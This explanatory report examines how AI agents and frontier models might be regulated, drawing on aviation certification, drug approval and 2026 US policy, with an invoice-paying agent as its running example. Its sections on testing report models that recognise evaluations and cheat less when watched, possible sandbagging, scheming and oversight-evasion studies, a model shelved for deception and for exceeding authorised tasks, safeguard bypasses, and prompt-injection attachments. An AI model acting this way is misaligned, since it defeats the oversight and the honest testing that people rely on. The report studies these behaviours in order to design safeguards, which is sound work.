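California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, objects that these laws do not guarantee that the framework is any good, because a developer can comply by setting itself a weak test and passing it, and can relax its commitments when they become inconvenient.

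ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for the content of every framework. The rules would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI uses spending where the state laws use revenue, so its rules would also cover well-funded start-ups.

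Each framework would have to address five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, including loss of control over a model

For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would specify which results would require it to act and when it would notify the government. The framework would also have to state the conditions for stopping development or release.

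ARI distinguishes compliance, whether a developer does what its framework promises, from adequacy, whether that framework meets the federal minimum. Private bodies could eventually take over much of the work of checking compliance, but ARI would always reserve the judgement of adequacy for the government. A company that promised one hour of cyber testing and carried it out would be compliant, but its framework would be inadequate under any serious minimum.

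The regulator would draw on companies' practices, government analysis and independent research, but it would not simply adopt the industry average. If one developer showed that a stronger protection worked, the regulator could require all developers to use it in the next round. States could still set stricter rules.

ARI's plan would fix a weakness in the state laws, which leave companies to write their own standard. It would do little for the invoice firm, because ARI deliberately limits the plan to a handful of developers and the firm's main risk comes from the permissions it gives its agent. A federal minimum for frameworks would need a separate minimum for deployed agents as well, covering at least identity, least privilege and logs.

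### Whether standards would freeze immature practice

Critics argue that early standards turn current guesses into lasting obligations. There is some evidence for this. Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers published their main catalogues of attacks on agents too late for the drafting of the European cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents did not yet reflect them. The protocols are also unsettled. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, relies on a version of the OAuth authorisation standard that was still a draft. A law that named the protocol or that version of OAuth could oblige companies to keep using it after something safer had appeared.

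To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

One remedy is to have the binding rule specify an outcome. For example, a law could require that a stolen credential be useless once the agent's task has ended, without naming a protocol. Companies could then change their technology without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. Outcomes are harder for a small firm to verify than features, so the regulator would also need to publish and update a list of accepted methods.

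The other remedy is to revise standards on a schedule. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the formal vote on a draft that passed its public enquiry, hold the comments over for the next version and start preparing that version immediately after publication. Singapore revised its framework within four months, adding advice on risks from several agents working together and on reviewing changes to an agent. It could move this quickly partly because the framework is voluntary. Companies need time to adapt to a binding standard, and many could not keep up with a new version every four months.

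ARI's plan includes regular reviews and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It would also bar the regulator from lowering the level of safety from one review to the next. That would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules, but it could also make a useless test hard to remove. To address this, ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement as long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink. The regulator would then have to measure that margin, which is much harder than checking whether a company ran a test.

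The objection is strongest against detailed rules for technology that is still changing, and much weaker against separate identities and least privilege, which security specialists have recommended for ordinary software for decades. A legislature could require both now and delay rules on delegation between agents until the protocols are stable.

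## Numerical safety targets and the limits of testing

A numerical safety target limits how often a system may fail, for example to one wrong payment in 10,000. Aviation has used such targets for decades, although testing alone can confirm only the less demanding ones. AI agents are harder to test than aircraft parts because their failures cluster, attackers look for ways to cause them, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

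### Failure rates and severity in aviation

Aviation regulators tolerate frequent failures if they are trivial, but a failure that would destroy an aircraft must be almost impossible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, both apply this principle in a rule numbered 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted average rate |
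|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the American rule, added the "hazardous" class, which Europe already had.

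The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of one systems-related accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, so each could occur at most once per billion hours.

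The European text, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Engineers can show this for hardware by calculation. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two pumps that share a power supply would not count as independent.

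The FAA uses the numbers to support engineering judgement, not to replace it. A calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The manufacturer must also classify the failure correctly. Boeing underrated the severity of a failure on the 737 MAX before two fatal crashes.

### Software and development rigour

Butler and Finelli explain why software needs different treatment in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A pump wears out, but a program's faults are there from the start and appear when it receives particular inputs. A backup copy doesn't help, because it fails on the same input. Even programs written by separate teams for the same job may not fail independently.

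Regulators therefore look at how carefully a company developed its software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, as one way to show this. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing and checking software, and describes the evidence needed to show that a company has met them. The number of objectives depends on the worst failure the software could cause. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, counts 71 at Level A, for catastrophic failures, and 62 at Level C, for major ones.

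EASA explained, in reply to an objection from Airbus, that for development errors "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. Level A therefore describes how rigorously a company worked, not a measured failure rate.

Under the FAA's guidance, engineers write down every requirement and verify that the design meets it. This approach is hard to apply to a language model because the model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can point to the part of it that implements "never pay the same invoice twice". A firm can still use the approach for the ordinary software around the model, including the code that enforces a payment limit.

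### The rule of three

The rule of three is a quick way to work out what a run of tests without failures proves. Suppose that an agent fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

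n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time.

To confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours, an aircraft maker would need three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log them. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in software that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a failure.

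Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would put more unproven cars on public roads.

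### How many tests the invoice agent needs

The invoice firm's target is much less demanding. To show that at most one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the firm needs about 30,000 tests without an error, which equals three days of the agent's normal work. Even after passing them all, the agent could still make one wrong payment a day.

| Clean payments in a row | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong payments this allows at 10,000 a day |
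|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 11 million | About 1 in 3.7 million | About 1 a year |

Over an eight-hour day, one wrong payment is 0.125 failures an hour, about 125 times the rate that aviation permits for minor failures.

An agent that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true error rate were one in 20,000, half the target rate, it would have only a 22% chance of making 30,000 payments without a mistake. After one mistake, the firm would need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each invoice. At one minute per invoice, checking 30,000 would take a clerk 500 hours.

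Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically claim only "relatively modest" reliability for software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warns that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. The invoice agent's ordinary accuracy is well suited to measurement because its tests are short and the target is modest.

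### Where the calculation fails for agents

The rule of three works only if the test invoices resemble the real ones, the tests are independent, failures happen at random and the agent stays the same. None of these conditions is safe to assume for an agent.

Small differences between test tasks and real ones can affect an agent's performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. Most handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse on reworded instructions with the same meaning. An invoice agent that passes a test with "pay by Friday" might therefore fail on "due at the end of the week".

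The tests can contain errors. One of the two sets simulates customer service, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A firm that wants to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000 needs an answer key that is wrong less often than that.

Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the firm makes 30,000 test invoices from 300 templates, and the agent's success depends entirely on the template. The firm has then run only 300 independent tests, so an error rate of 1%, or 100 wrong payments a day, remains possible. Similarly, a set of tests that Anthropic used to see whether its models would commit blackmail or other serious crimes consisted of many similar variants of just three scenarios, according to the company's report on Claude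 Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025).

Copies of an agent can also fail together. An error rate of one in 10,000 gives 365 wrong payments a year, but they may not be spread evenly. If a large supplier introduces an invoice layout that the agent misreads, all 365 could go out in under 18 minutes, and other firms using the same agent could make the same error that morning. A second agent that checks the first may miss the same errors, even if it runs on a different model. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models in their customer service tests. This is a reason to doubt that the models' errors are independent, though it doesn't prove that they fail on the same cases.

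Attackers break the assumption of randomness. If the agent resists 99.9% of malicious attachments, a thief who sends 1,000 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then send the successful attachment to every firm that uses the same agent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in text the agent reads. A good score means that known attacks work less often, but it can't measure how likely a determined attacker is to find a new one.

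Updating an agent restarts the count of error-free runs. The FAA expects a manufacturer that changes aircraft software to analyse what the change affects and decide which checks to repeat, but nobody can reliably predict which behaviours will change with a new AI model. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet against prompt injection but showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than an earlier model. If the invoice agent's developer replaces its model, the 30,000 clean payments are evidence only about the old agent. Rerunning the same tests after fixing an error doesn't restore the evidence either, because the developer now knows the tests.

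### Models that recognise tests

Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The scores depend partly on how researchers ask, since questions chosen to suit one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08.

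The ability to recognize tests is also spreading. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test and real prompts in all six models it studied, and Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 did not always state that it recognized a test.

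It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

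*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that showed the opposite error, in which a test makes a model look safer than it is. The task offered an easy way to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by calling the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. Still, if one sentence can cut cheating by a factor of almost five, a clean test record may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use.

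Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimated whether this made the model look better or worse, which readers need to know to correct the results.

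Some evaluators have refused to draw conclusions from such tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail tests for Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for the same reason. A less drastic option is to measure recognition alongside behaviour, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) when they tested whether models would sabotage safety research.

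The invoice firm can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent real invoices while clerks still make the payments. The agent then has fewer clues that it is being tested, although it may notice that its own payments never reach the bank.

### Staged deployment

Staged deployment means giving an agent more work and more power as its record improves. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed trial to real work. They want the requirements to rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but would be unacceptable working alone.

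The invoice agent could start by drafting payments for a clerk to send. After 3,000 correct drafts, it might pay small bills to accounts the firm has used before, and after 30,000 it might pay larger ones. A payment should count as correct only after the firm has had time to discover a mistake, since a supplier may take a month to complain about a missing payment.

Staged deployment can largely replace artificial tests of everyday accuracy, because the tasks are real. It cannot show that a rare disaster won't happen, since a trial of a few weeks will probably not include one. It is also unsuitable for finding failures that the firm could not tolerate even once. After a major update, the agent should return to an earlier stage.

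### Limits on the size of a loss

The firm can also make failures less harmful. The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the result is not catastrophic. For the invoice firm, this means assuming the model will at some point do the worst thing its permissions allow.

A simple daily cap might not work if the firm normally pays out €2 million a day. The firm could instead have the bank block the agent from sending more than €20,000 a day in total to new or recently changed accounts. A poisoned attachment could then cost the firm up to €20,000 a day until someone noticed, whatever the agent's error rate. As in the aviation table, the firm can tolerate a less severe failure more often, so it needs fewer tests of the agent. The cap is simple software, which the firm or the bank can test thoroughly.

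A cap works only for harms that someone can count and block, and it does not make the agent more accurate. It can't limit the damage if the agent sends a confidential contract to the wrong company. It also wouldn't stop repeated errors with familiar suppliers, such as paying every bill twice.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It can combine test results with other kinds of evidence, so it is useful where no feasible number of tests would be enough. The autonomy case that Feng and colleagues proposed is a safety case about a single property.

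The invoice firm might claim in its case that fraud through changed account numbers will cost it no more than €100,000. It would argue that the bank caps payments to changed accounts at €20,000 a day and that a clerk phones suppliers to confirm every change within five working days. The evidence would include the bank's settings, a test in which the firm tries to exceed the cap, and records of the calls. A critic can challenge each step, for instance by asking what happens when the clerk is on holiday. The claim doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so it would still hold if the model changed, as long as the cap and the calls stayed in place.

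Safety cases for the most capable models rely more heavily on tests. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind argued that its latest Gemini models at the time could not successfully scheme, meaning deceive their developer to pursue their own goals. The researchers tested two abilities they consider necessary for scheming: understanding the situation the model is deployed in, and getting around oversight. They argued that a model that fails these tests is very likely unable to scheme successfully in real use.

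This argument does not require predicting whether a model would try to deceive anyone, but it assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. Li and colleagues warn that models may deliberately underperform in tests of ability. The conclusion may also not hold for the next release. In their study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at telling tests from real use, so a developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model and abandon the argument once a model passed them.

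## Approval before release and after changes

A safety case offers little protection if the company can release its agent before an outsider has read the case. Release rules determine who must agree before the company can release the agent. Airliners and new drugs need a regulator's approval, which usually takes years. In December 2026, no US law required approval for an AI model, although the government had restricted access to new models twice that summer.

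### Four kinds of release rule

| Rule | What the company submits | Who decides | Usual time | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Nothing in advance; it signs a statement and keeps the evidence | The company | No wait | The company holds the product back; if it releases a bad one, authorities can order it off the market |
| Notice with a waiting period | A description of the product and its tests | The company, unless the regulator objects in time | A fixed period, such as 30 days | The company must answer the objection before it goes ahead |
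| Third party's certificate | Technical documents and often the product itself | A licensed private body | Months | The company fixes the faults and applies again |
| Regulator's approval | All the evidence that the rules demand | The regulator | Months to years | The product stays off the market until the company satisfies the regulator or wins an appeal |

The EU AI Act relies on self-declaration for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The provider of an agent that screens job applications will check the agent itself against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. An outside body has to examine some biometric systems. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so its seller does not have to sign a declaration.

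A company that wants to test a drug on people in the United States sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days, unless the FDA orders a hold. The trial could therefore go ahead even if the FDA were too busy to read the plan, whereas under an approval rule the same backlog would keep the product off the market.

### Aircraft type certification

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each new design. The maker and the FAA first agree which rules apply, including special conditions for any feature that existing rules do not cover, and then how the maker will prove that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The maker does most of the work, FAA engineers check the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. A new type usually takes five to nine years. If the design does not meet a rule, the FAA withholds the certificate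 until the maker changes the design or shows that it is equally safe in some other way.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's staff. An approved company selects employees who review documents and accept test results on the FAA's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft better than most outsiders could, but their employer lost money when they refused an approval. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation of the MAX.

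### How the 737 MAX passed

The first 737 received its certificate in 1967, and Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to it. When a design is certified this way, reviewers focus on what has changed. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines, which altered its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

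Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. Yet in a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result. Because of the lower rating, the rule against single failures causing a catastrophe also did not prevent Boeing from relying on one sensor.

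False sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's corrected software compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event. In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until the agency itself has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

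A developer makes the same kind of assumption when it rates an agent's mistakes as minor because a clerk will catch them. The invoice agent would send three more payments in the ten seconds that Boeing's test pilot needed to react. Anyone who approves such an agent should ask for reaction times measured from ordinary clerks doing their normal work.

### Drugs and medical devices

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. Phase 1 usually gives it to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. The company then submits all the results, and the FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for priority drugs. For most new compounds, that period starts after an initial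 60-day check. If the FDA refuses, it sends a letter listing the faults, and the company can run more trials and try again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system.

The phases of drug trials are a compulsory form of staged deployment, since more people receive the drug only after the previous group's results look acceptable. But a drug remains the same molecule throughout the trials, while an agent may go through dozens of versions in that time.

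Medical devices change more often, and the FDA has a full route and a short route for reviewing them. The full route, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices such as implanted pacemakers. The maker has to prove that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide, although reviews often take longer.

Under the short route, known as 510(k), the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it less safe or effective. Most applicants don't need a clinical trial, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to reply. A device that fails the comparison needs full approval, unless the maker persuades the FDA that its risk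 is low enough for a less strictly regulated class.

The short route is weak because each device can differ slightly from the last, so after many generations the newest may have little in common with any device tested on patients. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the American market this way without clinical trials. The company recalled its ASR hips worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed them replaced.

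Agents could drift in the same way. Suppose a regulator accepted each new version of the invoice agent as equivalent if it made at most 10% more errors than the version before. After 13 versions, the error rate could be almost three and a half times the original. An equivalence rule for agents should therefore compare every version with a fixed standard.

### When a change needs new approval

A device maker needs new FDA clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it gives the device a major new use. The maker first decides for itself whether a change meets this test. If it decides that the change is too small to need clearance, it records its reasons and keeps selling the device. This process works better for a new casing than for retraining software that learns from data, because retraining can affect every result the software gives.

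In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In a plan for an AI device, the maker describes each intended change, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any update that complies with it without another application.

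For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker could release the update if it found at least as many strokes as the old version on a fresh set of scans and raised no more false alarms than the plan allowed. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. The maker would need a new application to teach the software to look for tumours, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

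### An agent whose model changes every few weeks

If the invoice agent's seller replaced its model every four weeks, each version would be out of date before a 30-day review of it was finished. Without any review, the firm would be trusting a new model with its bank account every four weeks.

A change control plan could allow the seller to install newer models from the same developer and add invoice languages named in the plan. Before each replacement, the new version would process three days of real invoices alongside the old one, but would be unable to make payments. If the two versions disagreed on 1% of the 30,000 invoices, a clerk could check those 300 in five hours, at a minute each. The clerk would also need to check a sample of the invoices where the versions agreed, since both could make the same mistake. Testers would send the new version fresh poisoned attachments, and the seller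 would keep the old version ready in case the new one failed.

The plan would not cover new powers. If the firm wanted the agent to change suppliers' bank details or grant credit, the agent would need a new approval even if its model stayed the same.

The FDA's method won't transfer completely. A stroke detector has one narrow job, but a general office agent may have hundreds, and nobody can write a useful test for each. The seller may also not control when the model changes, because the model's developer can retire the old version. The seller would need a contract with the developer that keeps both versions available during testing. No regulator offers such a plan for invoice agents, but the firm could put these terms in its contract with the seller.

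### The US order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

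The order is weaker than a notice rule because developers need not notify anyone and the government gains no power to object. It expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) adds that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already ran voluntary tests with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

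Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a model without an approval law. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

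Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the models, according to Quartz. They found no universal way around the safeguards, yet the government still intervened within three days. A release rule must therefore also specify when the authorities may withdraw a model that has passed its tests.

In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI announced a public release about two weeks later, after tests by CAISI. A White House official denied having cleared the model and said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had complied with the request, although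 there was no published test to pass and no decision to appeal.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises the government for acting case by case and warns that allies may stop relying on American models. The voluntary system did not fully answer this criticism. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House discussed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that the White House announced on 4 December that AI companies had agreed to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027.

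### Who should be able to block a release

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He wants an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The AI body's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. At first, companies would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

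The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, so a highly capable model would be covered even if its training had used little computing power. It could test whether agents deceive people or try to get around safeguards. It would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests of its own. Models below the frontier would be exempt, including one that ran an invoice agent with full access to a bank account.

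FINRA mainly licenses and disciplines firms and brokers, so a compulsory test for each model would be closer to aircraft certification. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration considered the idea in July. The administration later circulated a draft order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft then stalled.

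Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, and compares this to the FAA's power over aircraft. His company's detailed proposal (Anthropic, 2026) is milder. An outside evaluator would regularly examine a large developer's models and risk reports, but the developer would not need permission for each release. An agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

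To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court and should not act on its own view of the risk. This would make it harder for a government that disliked a company to invent a safety reason for blocking its model. But the agency would also have to wait if it spotted a danger the evaluator had missed.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a commentary on the plan with the same title, Khan (2026) objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead.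 A bipartisan draft bill in the House relies on audits and also gives no agency a veto.

OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, but does not say where to set them. Anthropic would require a new system card if a model became materially more capable in one of four areas of catastrophic risk, or if its safeguards became materially weaker. A decline in performance on ordinary tasks, such as reading invoices, would not by itself trigger the requirement.

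### GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes withhold models that fail their own safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, both serious faults in an agent with access to a bank account. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

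The case is good evidence that self-declaration can stop a release, even when doing so costs the company money, but weaker evidence that companies can do without outside approval. OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result, and no law would have stopped it from lowering the mark. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases. A less careful competitor would avoid that delay.

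### Delay, capture and the cost of releasing first

Thalidomide is the classic example in favor of requiring approval before release. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the drug's American distributor for better evidence of safety, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application. In countries where thalidomide was sold, around 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. But patients may also die while a useful drug is under review. Amodei himself worries that slow drug regulators will delay treatments that AI helps to discover.

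A thirty-day delay is short compared with the years it takes to approve an airliner, but it is long for an AI company that replaces its model every month. A delay can also leave users with an older model that has known security faults, so an approval rule needs a fast exception for urgent repairs.

Capture is a separate danger, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that large developers already have the lawyers and government contacts to deal with a complicated process. Start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about the White House framework, which the big companies had read and most open-source developers had not. Khan worries about who writes the tests. If CAISI depends on developers for its methods and measurements, a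 neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. Boeing's influence over the FAA came partly from the same kind of dependence, since its engineers knew things that the agency did not.

Publishing the tests' general methods would help, as long as the exact questions stayed secret. Government staff could also run the tests. Khan points out that this may be quicker than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

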